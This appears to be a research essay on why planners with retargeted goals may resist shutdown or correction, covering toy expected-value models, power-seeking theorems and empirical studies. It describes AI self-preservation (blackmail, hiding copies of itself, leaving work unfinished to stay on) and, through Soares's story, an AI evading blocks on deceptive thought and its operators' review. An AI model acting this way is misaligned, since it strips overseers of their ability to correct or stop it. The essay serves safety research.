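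Suppose the staff may reassign the library system to cataloguing letters. Some maps are folded in with the letters, so it would still catalogue 1,000 maps. With V = 10 and S = 1, the expected loss is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. The system would lose only 1 by blocking the change, so the search still selects a plan that blocks it. The expected loss is slightly smaller than for shutdown because pursuing the new target also partly achieves the old one.

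With these numbers, the planner does better by blocking a change of target whenever the new target would lead it to achieve less than half as much, as measured by the current target. A small correction, such as a new rule for spelling place names, would barely reduce that amount, so the planner would not resist it. Replacing a badly mistaken target would probably reduce it to almost nothing, so the planner would probably block the change. Developers who tested the system only with small corrections could therefore wrongly conclude that it accepts correction in general.

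Hudson notes that an agent may have an incentive to accept an update that affects its capabilities as well as its goal. If the letters project came with equipment fast enough for the system to catalogue 12,000 maps along the way, S would exceed V, and the search would tend to favor plans that encourage the reassignment.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, raise a philosophical objection to the usual account of goal preservation. They argue that instrumental rationality, which means choosing suitable means to one's ends, does not require an agent to keep its goals. In their view, an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so the agent isn't failing to take a necessary means to any goal it has.

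The objection has less force against the search considered here, which takes in a target and returns the plan that scores best on it. The search scores plans before the target changes. A plan that permits the change scores worse on the current target, so the search returns one that prevents it, whether or not a rational agent would have to make that choice. The objection would apply more directly to a system that judged each part of the future by the target it would have at that point, because such a system would not have this reason to prevent a change. The goal-change argument therefore depends on the system ranking plans by its present target, which is also what makes retargeting useful.

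### Before and after an edit

A system may resist retargeting because it changes the system's goal. The procedure in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* partly avoids this problem by setting the target directly. If developers make the edit while the system is paused, it can't plan a response. When it restarts, it plans for the new target, so the old target no longer gives it a reason to resist the edit.

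The old target can still matter if the system expected the edit, because overwriting the target would not undo what the system did before the pause. It could have hidden a copy of itself, misled the developers about which part of the network to change, or set up another program to continue its work.

After the edit, the search judges further changes by the new target. The developers have removed one reason to resist correction but supplied another, because the next edit threatens the new target just as this edit threatened the old one. A single successful edit would be enough if the new target were exactly right, but Wentworth's proposal involves repeated edits, which raise p. If the library system knows that a change is certain (p = 1), it does better to block the change unless the replacement would achieve at least nine-tenths of what the current target would, compared with half when p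 = 0.2.

Conditions also change between edits. Early in training, the system may know nothing about the developers or have no way to interfere with them. Later, it may understand the editing procedure and have several ways to affect it. An early success therefore does not show that the last correction, made when the system is most capable, will be as easy.

### What the derivation needs

Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, attributes self-preserving behaviour to a combination of a goal, an environment, the actions available and awareness of the situation. For shutdown, the derivation needs four things:

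- **Awareness of the switch.** A system that doesn't know people can stop it will put p at zero, whatever the true probability is.
- **A means of blocking it.** The system must be able to affect whether people press the switch or whether pressing it works. Access to the hardware would do, but so might a conversation with the person in charge.
- **A stake in later time.** The target must depend on something that the system would do after the moment of shutdown. If the last map is already in the catalogue, V and S are equal.
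- **A cheap enough method.** The expected benefit must exceed the cost, including the risk of getting caught.

Greater capability tends to supply the first two items and reduce the effort the fourth requires, because a more capable system usually knows more about its situation, has more options and wastes less effort in using them. Developers can counter this by limiting the system's access to tools or improving their monitoring, but they have to keep up with its abilities. The third item depends mainly on the target, which developers choose when they retarget the planner.

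The proposals for targets that would escape the argument each work on a different part of the interference condition:

| Proposed target | Part of the condition it changes | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to a human | V and S | After an instruction to stop, carrying on is worth less than stopping. |
| A short time horizon | V − S | Work after the horizon doesn't count, so shutdown loses little. |
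| Neutrality about shutdown | V − S, or the role of p | Shutdown is worth as much as continuing, or the search ignores its own influence on the chance of shutdown. |
| Rules of conduct | c | Tampering or deception counts against a plan even if it succeeds. |

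## Why removing the subgoal may not keep it out

If developers find that a system avoids shutdown, they could try to remove the behaviour by retargeting the search or by training the system further until it stops avoiding shutdown. How well either method works depends on where the behaviour comes from.

### Three sources of the same behaviour

Avoiding shutdown might be part of the target, and the system would then value staying on for its own sake. It might be a stored habit, such as a rule of thumb or a ready-made solution that the system built up under an earlier target and still applies. Or the network might not store it anywhere, and the search would derive it whenever the current target and circumstances made it worthwhile. At other times, someone inspecting the network would find nothing to delete.

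| Source of shutdown avoidance | Effect of retargeting | Effect of training against the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The target | Removes it, if the new target leaves it out | May remove it, or may only teach the system to hide it |
| A stored habit | Leaves it in place | Should weaken it in situations like those used in training |
| A fresh derivation by the search | Prevents it only if staying on doesn't help the new target | Has nothing stored to remove, but may block familiar routes to it |

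It is hard to tell from what a system says whether it worked out an argument against shutdown from its task or learned it in training. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes language models trained to argue against shutdown by pointing to losses such as unfinished work and accumulated context. One of these models played a university help-desk assistant during an account migration. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, but the model recommended keeping itself available and cited its troubleshooting experience. A planner might have derived the same argument from the job, but this model had learned it in training.

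Changing the circumstances is more informative. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models decisions about themselves, such as whether to accept deletion. When agents resisted, they cited their own fate in 37% of cases and the task in 30%. Replacing permanent deletion with a restricted mode cut resistance citing the agent's own fate from 10% to 3% of all episodes, while resistance citing the task stayed at 12%. Making the work less likely to fail without the agent roughly halved resistance citing the task and left resistance citing the agent's own fate unchanged.

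In the task cases, resistance fell when less of the task was at stake, as it should for a derived subgoal. The other cases look more like a habit or part of the target. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that stated reasons can be misleading, but one of their comparisons doesn't depend on those reasons. A coding agent that had to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of episodes, and in 54% when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of some notes.

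*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) is more cautious about two earlier studies of self-preservation. It concludes that their evidence can't yet distinguish a subgoal of this kind from simpler patterns triggered by the scenarios' design.

### Habits that outlast a target

Wentworth argues that a planner's rules of thumb depend mostly on its environment, partly because most plans share certain constraints. His other reason is that distant parts of the world mostly affect each other through a small number of summary quantities, and influencing those quantities is useful for many purposes. If he is right, many of the planner's rules of thumb will survive retargeting.

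Staying operational is also a recurring subproblem, so a search might store solutions to it. A system that spent its training keeping long jobs running might have stored methods for surviving restarts, regaining lost access or persuading operators to wait. Replacing the target would leave those methods available.

How much this matters depends on what the stored item does. Wentworth thinks stored solutions mostly speed up a search without steering it. If so, a stored method for keeping people away from the off switch would go unused until a new plan called for it, but it would make blocking the switch easier. In the library example, the system with 4,000 maps left the switch alone because blocking it would have lost 1 unit, while the expected loss from shutdown was only 0.8. If a ready-made method reduced the loss from blocking to 0.5, the system would block the switch.

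A rule of thumb that does steer the search could cause more trouble. If the system had learned to discard every plan in which it goes offline, it might resist shutdown even when shutdown would not interfere with its target. The language model that kept picking up useless keys in Arghal and colleagues' grids may have been following a similar rule.

Shah objects that training builds in shortcuts suited to a single goal, which implies that fewer habits would carry over to a new goal. But a habit of staying on is less specialised than most, because it helps with many goals.

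### What training against the behaviour changes

Training can target a habit directly by rewarding the system for behaving differently in the situations that trigger it, but it is hard to cover enough of those situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude models from taking harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, in fictional dilemmas. The first attempt used about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced a dilemma much like those in the tests and did not take the harmful option. Training on these reduced the average rate of harmful actions only from 22% to 15% across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

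Transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values brought the rate down to about 3%. Training on about one twenty-eighth as much text, in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice, matched the best result from the transcripts modelled on the tests. The model trained this way also did better on a broader automated assessment. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in those tests but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

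This suggests that training on actions alone can suppress a behaviour only in situations like those in training, while training on reasons has a more general effect. It doesn't establish whether training on reasons changes the target or a broader habit. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents about intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand. Models that behave well after training may therefore have different targets.

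### A story about a blocked line of thought

Training has the least to change when the search works out the behaviour anew. Nate Soares's *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) illustrates this difficulty with a fictional AI that is designing something like a bacterium with a diamond-like shell and sends experiments to a laboratory staffed by people. Its developers have trained it so thoroughly against deception that internal mechanisms detect and stop deceptive thoughts as they begin.

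One day the AI prepares an unusually long set of instructions and checks what might go wrong. It finds that long instructions have led to disproportionately long delays at the laboratory. Extrapolating from those delays, it estimates a chance of more than 1% that the new instructions will lock up the laboratory for 200 years. The delays happen because the operators are reading the long messages and deciding whether to discard them. The AI doesn't remember any discarded messages, because the developers deliberately kept such interruptions out of its training.

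The AI can't ask how to avoid the operators' review, because that thought would count as deceptive. But it can investigate an unexplained delay, as any competent planner would. It learns that delays are also longer for novel work and vary with the style of the operators' questions that day. Then its thoughts start to stall because they have come too close to the question it can't ask.

A part of the AI that monitors its progress detects the stall and schedules a follow-up, which also stalls. The AI then tries translating the question into an abstract graph (a network of points and weighted connections), a method that has worked on other problems. Some of the points represent operators, and the weights represent how carefully each one tends to check the AI's messages. A brute-force search of the graph finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen or so small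 requests first. The mechanisms that block deceptive thoughts don't react because they have never had to work on graphs. Extending them to graphs might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or route network traffic.

In the last part of the story, the AI translates the solution back into ordinary terms and finds that it already had all the knowledge it needed. It concludes that something must be interfering with its thinking about certain topics, and it sets out to fix the fault.

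Soares calls the story unlikely and far too specific, and expects real systems to reason in stranger ways. He argues that each step is useful and harmless in itself, so developers can't train all of them away without making the AI less intelligent. The reason for deceiving the operators is "a fact about the world rather than the AI", and a planner that is good at finding useful facts can reach it in many ways.

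The same thing can happen with shutdown. Suppose the library has trained its map-cataloguing system never to think about the off switch. The staff turn the system off whenever its queue is empty. The system notices unexplained gaps in its work, finds that they follow an empty queue, and treats this as a scheduling problem. It starts leaving a few maps unfinished every evening. It now avoids shutdown, although nothing in its plan refers to shutdown, the switch or the staff.

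A system could also get around a block by delegating. Soares describes an AI that decides it isn't smart enough for a job and writes another AI to do it. The first AI could leave the block out of the new one without having a deceptive thought. This is one reason Soares and colleagues define corrigibility to cover any new agents a system creates.

Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, read a draft and doubted the details. He asked why the nearest unblocked strategy would be a translation into graphs rather than something more mundane, and Soares agreed that this was a fair question. Xu also thought that most people working on honesty want AI systems to report their own reasoning faithfully, not just to be penalized for visible deception. Soares replied that he had met researchers at major laboratories who thought the penalty alone might well be enough. He added that shallow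 training in honest reporting could fail in a similar way as systems became more capable.

### Changing the fact or blocking the thought

*Deep Deceptiveness* offers two remedies. One is to ensure that deception wouldn't help the AI achieve its goals. However hard the AI then thought about whether to deceive its operators, the correct answer would still be no. The other is to ensure that the AI never combines its thoughts in a way that leads to deception. This requires a detailed understanding of how the AI thinks, and probably also limits on the subjects it may consider and people to review any clever new combination of ideas.

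Retargeting is an attempt at the first remedy. Whether avoiding shutdown is useful depends on the target, so developers can make it less useful by changing the target, without having to foresee every way the search might arrive at it. But avoiding shutdown will still be useful for some new targets. If the library's system switches from maps to letters, for example, shutdown will interrupt its work on the letters.

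A target that favours accepting shutdown might also help counter a leftover habit of avoiding it. The habit would interfere with reaching that target, so a capable search may correct it or work around it. If the target is indifferent to shutdown, correcting the habit doesn't serve the target, and the habit could persist until someone trains it away.

### Could the search protect a dislike?

In the comments on the post, Steven Byrnes objected that the story's set-up made failure inevitable. The AI applied its full intelligence to the engineering problem, but its honesty was only a set of blocks on its thinking. If it also wanted to be honest, and endorsed that desire on reflection, it would work just as hard at honesty. It might look for ways its plans could mislead people and count each one it caught as a success.

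The target can therefore include a dislike of avoiding shutdown. Leaving maps unfinished to stay switched on would then count against a plan, so finding and removing such side effects would improve it. The search's ability to rediscover useful subgoals would help the developers.

Byrnes did not claim to know how to train such a desire reliably. One problem is that penalising an AI for deception looks much the same as penalising it for getting caught. Another commenter expected penalties to produce only reflexes, which a reflective AI would probably treat as obstacles to its real goal. Byrnes thought this could happen but saw no reason the engineering goal must win, since each desire obstructs the other and the outcome may depend on which is stronger or formed first. He agreed that penalties might be a poor method, because an AI that finds deception aversive may also find it aversive to check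 whether a plan is deceptive, and so avoid checking.

One commenter suggested also making the AI averse to getting around its own aversion, and compared this to a business whose owners refuse to break certain rules. Someone proposes restating a problem as a path through an abstract space, letting a program find the path, and hiring contractors to follow it. Owners who cared about the rules would recognise this as a way around them and insist on checking what the contractors would do. Critics replied that a check broad enough to catch every disguised violation would also block much useful thinking, and that building an AI that sincerely applied it would be about as hard as giving the AI the right goal.

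Experiments on trained models give this reply only limited support. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents about Claude's principles lasted through later reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a harder test, in which later training rewarded models for breaking rules they had learned. Models whose rules were grounded in values ended up about as harmful as models that had learned bare rules, and argued about as often that the rule against harm did not apply. The grounding therefore did little to protect the rules. But the pressure in this test came from training imposed from outside, so the result doesn't show what a planner would do with a dislike that was part of its target.

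### Steering a model's answers about shutdown

Developers can also try to change a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity as it runs, a method called activation steering. Davaripour (2026) applied it to a small language model with 0.8 billion parameters in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*. In each shutdown scenario, the model chose between KEEP, which leaves a process running, and STOP, which accepts the shutdown. The process was either the model itself or another program.

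The method worked as follows:

1. Davaripour calculated which change in the activity of one layer would most increase the model's preference for KEEP over STOP, and averaged this direction over 24 training scenarios.
2. A separate classifier judged whether a new prompt concerned shutdown.
3. If it did and the model preferred KEEP, the procedure pushed the activity in the opposite direction at up to five strengths, starting with the weakest.
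4. It accepted the first push that changed the answer to STOP without moving much probability away from the two valid answers. If none worked, it left the model alone.

The main test used 192 new scenarios, half of them about shutdown, and presented each with the answers in both orders. Steering changed 2 of the 84 eligible answers, which raised the share of STOP answers from 39.58% to 40.63%. A smaller validation set gave similar results, with 2 changes out of 39. Steering changed none of the model's decisions in scenarios unrelated to shutdown, even though the classifier wrongly flagged 8 of those 96 scenarios in the main test.

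The effect is even narrower than it appears from these numbers. All four changes came in scenarios where the model itself faced shutdown, and in each of them it already chose STOP when the answers appeared in the other order. Steering made its answers consistent across the two orders. Because the procedure changed so few answers, its lack of side effects is also less impressive.

A larger effect would still not show whether the subgoal regenerates. Davaripour measured only which next word the model preferred and draws no conclusion about the model's motives. A KEEP answer could come from the target, a habit, a derivation or a preference for one of the answer letters. The model also had no continuing task for shutdown to interrupt, and it could stay on only by choosing KEEP. Even if steering had turned every KEEP into a STOP, a planner with tools might still have found another way to stay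 on.

To test whether shutdown avoidance regenerates, researchers would need to give an agent a long task and several ways to avoid shutdown, suppress the ones it uses, and see whether it finds others. They would also need to repeat the test with a target that shutdown would not hinder. If the avoidance returned only when shutdown would hinder the target, that would be evidence that the search was deriving it from the target. If it returned with both targets, a stored habit would be the more likely explanation.

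## How many targets lead to shutdown avoidance

A planner whose target is to be switched off has no reason to avoid shutdown, but avoiding shutdown may still serve most targets. People can check this claim once they specify which targets to compare and how much weight each one gets. Without those choices, "most" has no meaning, because there are infinitely many possible targets.

### Six targets for Pac-Man

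One way to count targets is to take a single target and shuffle the values it gives to different outcomes. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man, simplified to three possible outcomes. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can reach either an apple or a cherry.

Suppose a target gives the three outcomes utilities, or scores, of 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to assign them:

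| Death | Apple | Cherry | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Die |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Die |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Stay alive |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Stay alive |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Stay alive |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Stay alive |

Two of the targets favour dying and four favour staying alive. More targets favour staying alive only because two of the three outcomes require it. With nine kinds of fruit instead of two, nine-tenths of the targets would favour staying alive.

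The same count applies to a change of target. Suppose the library's system could catalogue maps, letters or photographs, and the staff will restrict it to letters unless it stops them. If the utilities are again 10, 5 and 0, letters have the highest utility in two of the six assignments, and the system then loses nothing by accepting the restriction. In the other four, it does better by blocking the restriction, if blocking reduces its utility by less than the restriction would.

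### The theorem behind the count

Turner and Tadepalli call a set like these six targets an orbit. Let θ be a target that gives values to d outcomes, and let φ be a permutation, a rule for shuffling those values among the outcomes. The shuffled target is φ·θ, and the orbit of θ contains every target that shuffling can produce:

Orbit(θ) = {φ·θ : φ is a permutation of the d outcomes}

If the decision-maker can accept only some targets, the orbit includes only those.

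Now let A and B be two sets of outcomes, such as death and the two fruits. Let f(A | θ) be the probability that a decision-maker with target θ brings about an outcome in A. A target favours A if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ). The decision-maker is n-retargetable from A to B if, for each orbit, there are n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions for every target θ′ in the orbit that favours A:

1. Each permutation turns θ′ into a target that favours B, so f(B | φᵢ·θ′) > f(A | φᵢ·θ′).
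2. The decision-maker can accept the resulting target.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same target, even if they start from different targets that favour A.

Two permutations make Pac-Man 2-retargetable from death to fruit. One swaps the values of death and the apple, and the other swaps the values of death and the cherry.

Theorem 3.6 in the paper states that if a decision-maker is n-retargetable from A to B, then in every orbit at least n times as many targets favour B as favour A:

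|{θ′ ∈ Orbit(θ) : f(B | θ′) > f(A | θ′)}| ≥ n × |{θ′ ∈ Orbit(θ) : f(A | θ′) > f(B | θ′)}|

The proof works by counting. Suppose k targets in an orbit favour A. Applying φ₁ to them gives k targets that favour B, all distinct because a permutation never maps two targets to the same one. Applying each of the other permutations, up to φₙ, to the original k targets gives another k that favour B. By the third condition, none of these sets overlap, so at least nk targets favour B. In Pac-Man, k and n are both 2, which gives the four targets in the table.

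The decision-maker does not have to be a perfect planner. For example, a rule that picks one of the three outcomes at random keeps Pac-Man alive two-thirds of the time under every target. But the theorem doesn't apply to every rule. Turner and Tadepalli describe a "stubborn" rule that always chooses death. No permutation of the target changes its choice, so it is not retargetable from death to fruit.

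A system's target could control everything except its response to shutdown. For example, a Pac-Man program could walk into the ghost whenever an operator asks, and otherwise head for whichever fruit its target specifies. Developers could retarget it from apples to cherries, but no target would make it refuse the operator. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a planner that is useful for many tasks and still accepts shutdown. It applies when the target also determines the choice about shutdown, as it would if that choice were part of the search's plan.

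### From a count to a prediction

Counting the targets that lead to shutdown avoidance doesn't predict which target a system will have. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), makes the stronger claim that because most goals conflict with people's own, an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". That probability follows from the count only if a system is about as likely to end up with one target in an orbit as with any other, but developers don't choose targets at random.

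The count also depends on whether the targets rank final outcomes or only first actions. Turner and Tadepalli give an example from the game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose that only climbing down the ladder avoids death. Most targets that rank final outcomes then favour the ladder, because it keeps many outcomes within reach. But most targets that rank only the first action favour one of the four fatal actions.

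The paper's main application, also in Montezuma's Revenge, involves retargeting a training process. Researchers supply a reward function, which scores the items the player collects, and training produces a policy. No such reward function can make DQN, an older learning algorithm, learn to leave the first room. A better algorithm might learn to reach a sword a few rooms away. If it stays in the first room because the key there earns more than the sword, swapping the two rewards will make it leave. For this reason, Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable.

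The theorem in the 2022 paper *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power* counts reward functions rather than goals inside the trained network. The paper suggests that different rewards would instil different internal goals, but labels this as speculation. In a later post with the same title, Turner wrote that a 2021 paper on the subject strongly makes the mistake of treating reward as what a trained agent tries to maximise, and that the 2022 paper makes the mistake less strongly. Turner still considered the results informative about decision-makers that "care about things", such as how many diamonds a decision leads to.

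A retargeted search fits that last description because, by definition, it ranks plans by its target. The caveat therefore weakens predictions about ordinary training more than it weakens the argument about retargeting. Both still assume, without support, that every target in an orbit is equally likely.

### When more power is almost always better

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks what an observer could predict about an agent while knowing almost nothing about its goals. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utilities come from a random process that favours no outcome in advance, rules out no range of utilities, and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes.

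Tarsney measures power by the lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. There are four definitions of when position X gives more power than position Y, and each leads to a different prediction about a random agent choosing between them:

| Definition | X gives more power than Y if | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y does, and others besides | The agent is more likely to choose X than Y |
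| Interiority | X extends the range of lotteries beyond Y's in every direction | The agent is almost certain to choose X |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes | The agent is at least as likely to choose X as Y |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes | The agent is more likely to choose X than Y |

The second prediction is the strongest because, under interiority, X always contains a lottery slightly better than the best one in Y. Whatever its utilities, the agent can get this better lottery by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

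Survival usually counts as power in this sense. A destroyed agent can bring about only one lottery, namely whatever happens without it. A surviving agent could usually get that lottery by doing nothing, and others by acting. Survival is therefore better by the first definition and, Tarsney argues, typically also by the second, so almost every target would favour it.

This is a much stronger result than four targets out of six. The results differ because Pac-Man can't reach the outcome of death if it survives, whereas Tarsney's agent can survive and still reach any outcome its destruction would have led to. Real shutdowns may fall somewhere between these cases. For example, if the library's staff would replace the system with a better one, the old system couldn't bring about that replacement by staying on and doing nothing, but it might by switching itself off later.

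In the interference condition, p(V − S) > c, inclusion means that V is at least as large as S. Interiority means that V is larger than S for almost every target, so blocking is worthwhile if c is low enough. Tarsney makes the same point about risk. An agent that stands to gain power in the second sense will accept some chance of a bad outcome to get it, if the chance is small enough. How small it must be depends on the target, and the result does not quantify it.

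Most real choices also trade one kind of influence for another, and the definitions may not rank such options. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict the choices of random agents. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent has two options. One option lets the agent eliminate an outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each.

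An easy-to-please agent, with utility 1 for three outcomes and 0 for the fourth, gets 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. A hard-to-please agent, with utility 1 for a single outcome and 0 for the rest, gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Which option a random agent prefers therefore depends on which kind of agent is more common, and we can't infer that just from not knowing the agent's goals.

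The exception is an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. With nearly any target, an agent would favour seeking this power unless the attempt required a large sacrifice or its prospects were already very good. Tarsney says that real AI systems could turn out to be predictably averse to seeking power, and does not claim that their goals will be random.

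### Gallow's objection

Gallow points out that something may be valuable to have without being rational to pursue, a distinction missing from the usual argument. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few people try to become one because it would take a long time and they would probably fail. The interference condition already includes this distinction because it compares the benefit of blocking shutdown with the drawbacks.

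Gallow's mathematical results are harder to accommodate. They concern an agent with random desires, which every possible outcome is equally likely to satisfy. In a one-off choice between any two options, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. With more than two options, it is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. This doesn't clearly favour survival, because the future may be less predictable if a new and disruptive AI survives than if it is shut down.

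Biases appear once the agent has a series of choices to make. Suppose it can keep its present desires and choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that would lead it to choose a. If it cares only about whether it gets a or b, half of all possible desires favour b and give it a reason to keep them. The other half favour a, which it gets either way, so it is indifferent to the change. If it may also care about the change itself, there are three possible results: keeping its desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, or changing them and getting a. When the values of these results come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so the agent keeps its desires in two cases out of three.

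The same reasoning favours options that allow more choices later. If shutdown leads to one fixed outcome and staying on lets the agent choose between two others, staying on is best in two-thirds of cases, the same proportion as in the Pac-Man table. Gallow therefore agrees with Turner and Tadepalli about this kind of decision, but not about how much follows from it.

Gallow argues that an agent can be biased towards having more choices without being biased towards survival. In one example, an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing opens up more possible plans than stopping, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play, despite the risk to its survival. Whether such an agent protects itself therefore depends on its situation.

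Clark replies that one can derive the direction of the incentive to avoid an override without assuming any distribution over goals. If a particular system achieves more of its target by continuing to run, it has a reason to avoid shutdown, however rare such targets are. But Clark concedes to Gallow that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size "yields an incentive, not a prediction". Clark's claim still suits the argument about retargeting better than a claim about most targets, because developers can check it for the target they intend to use.

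Gallow also concedes that an agent biased towards preserving its desires may be unlikely to let people shut it down in order to change those desires. Gallow mainly disputes Bostrom's conclusion that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default, and avoiding correction falls well short of catastrophe.

In a related criticism, Sharadin (2025) argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and doubts that either of two existing accounts supports the argument's conclusions about danger. The search considered here at least has a definite standard, since a subgoal promotes the target if adding it to the plan raises the expected score.

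### An agent with several goals

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) challenges the inference that an agent will do something because it would help the agent achieve its goals. Money would help most people achieve many of their goals, but most wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because robbery would damage other goals they have, such as fairness and the welfare of others. Likewise, an AI system might achieve more of one goal by avoiding shutdown but still accept shutdown because it also cares about what people want.

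*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, also by Thorstad, states the missing premise: self-preservation would have to help with a wide range of complete sets of goals, after the agent has weighed any conflicts between the goals in each set. Showing that it helps with a wide range of single goals isn't enough. Establishing this premise requires assumptions about which goals are in the sets and how much each one counts.

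A defender of the shutdown argument can reply that retargeting removes the goals that hold the bank robber back. A trained system may have picked up some respect for people's wishes along with its other goals. If developers replace its target with "catalogue the maps", the system will still know what people want, but that knowledge will affect its choice of plans only where it is relevant to cataloguing the maps. Thorstad points out that language models understand morality well, and that GPT-4o refused a suggestion to infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, but this understanding would restrain a retargeted system only if the new target gave weight to morality.

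Developers could include respect for people's wishes in the new target, but they would have to give it enough weight. Suppose the target subtracts an amount w from the value of any plan that blocks the switch. The planner then gains from blocking when p(V − S) > c + w. In the library example with 10,000 maps, the expected loss from shutdown is 2 and blocking lowers the plan's value by 1, so a penalty of 1 is enough to prevent blocking. With 100,000 maps, the expected loss is 20 and the penalty would have to be 19. A fixed penalty fails when the expected loss is large enough, unless the target gives respect for people's wishes priority over the task.

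Thorstad also objects to counting states. He imagines developers replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, that the agent can never leave. If ten Dreamland states replaced Pac-Man's death, and the apple and cherry remained, ten-twelfths of the shuffled targets would favour Dreamland. Either most agents would choose Dreamland, in which case developers have an easy way to make them safe, or the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do. Tarsney's comparison by inclusion is less vulnerable to this objection because it doesn't count states. It relies on the fact that an agent that can still enter Dreamland later loses no options by staying out for now.

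Thorstad's last objection is that shuffling an agent's values reveals little about the actual agent. Someone who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would become a robber if the numbers were swapped, but that doesn't mean the person behaves well by luck. Listing more crimes the person could commit adds bad permutations without making any of them more likely.

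In a 2023 theorem, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar try to connect the permutations to training by assuming that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training data. Thorstad replies that modern systems generalise better than this assumption implies. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one.

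This objection is a good reason not to use the count as a forecast, but it doesn't show that the agent's actual target is safe. Developers who overwrite a target also can't rely on any good values that training might have produced, unless they put those values back.

### Choosing a target with care

Developers who retarget a system choose from a small and unusual part of the space of targets, so the share of all targets that favour avoiding shutdown matters less than the share of useful targets that do. Many useful targets favour avoiding it. In the Pac-Man example, the two targets that favour death are not useful to a developer who wants the agent to collect fruit. If a system's target is to do a long job that would stop without it, V is larger than S unless the target also takes account of shutdown. Carefully choosing a target for its usefulness can therefore make avoidance more likely.

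Avoiding shutdown is sometimes harmless or even welcome. Turner and Tadepalli say people would want a robotic cartographer to prevent its own deactivation if its goals matched theirs. Avoiding shutdown is dangerous when the target is useful but slightly wrong.

Developers can also choose carefully in the other direction, by looking for a target under which accepting shutdown scores better than avoiding it. Such targets may be rare among all permutations, but rarity alone doesn't make them hard to specify. It matters more how large an error it would take to reverse the preference. An inequality in one of Tarsney's proofs shows that if one option beats another by an amount δ, changing each outcome's utility by less than δ/2 can't reverse the preference. For example, if a target scores accepting shutdown 2 units above avoiding it, acceptance will still score higher when every outcome's value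 is wrong by less than 1 unit. If the target scores them equally, the smallest error could make either option score higher.

The fact that most targets lead to shutdown avoidance therefore doesn't refute a proposal that lets developers choose the target. But it is a good reason not to expect a target chosen only for a task to make the system accept shutdown. A developer who claims to have found an exception has to show that, in the situations where people would want to press the switch, V − S is zero or negative or blocking the switch would lose the system too much value to be worthwhile.

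## Targets that defer to a human

The inheritance claim has an obvious exception. A planner whose target consists entirely of deference to people should have no reason to resist their decision to switch it off. But researchers use "deference" for at least three different targets, and they don't all qualify:

- **Wishes:** bring about what the human wants.
- **Instructions:** do what the human says, and stop when told to.
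- **Correction:** keep the human able to correct the system.

The map-cataloguing system would behave differently under each of them:

| Target | The staff order a stop that the system considers a mistake | The off switch breaks before anyone needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes | May carry on, if it is confident that the staff would prefer the work finished | Repairs it only if that helps to get the staff what they want |
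| Instructions | Stops | Has no reason to repair it unless someone says so |
| Correction | Stops | Repairs it or reports the fault |

The target that Wentworth thought a system would most likely be able to express, "user intention", is closest to wishes.

### The off-switch game

A system that pursues a person's wishes might accept shutdown because it isn't sure what those wishes are. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalises this argument as a game between a human and an AI that aims to maximise the human's utility but doesn't know what that utility is. The AI moves first and has three options. It can take an action at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to approve it or switch the AI off.

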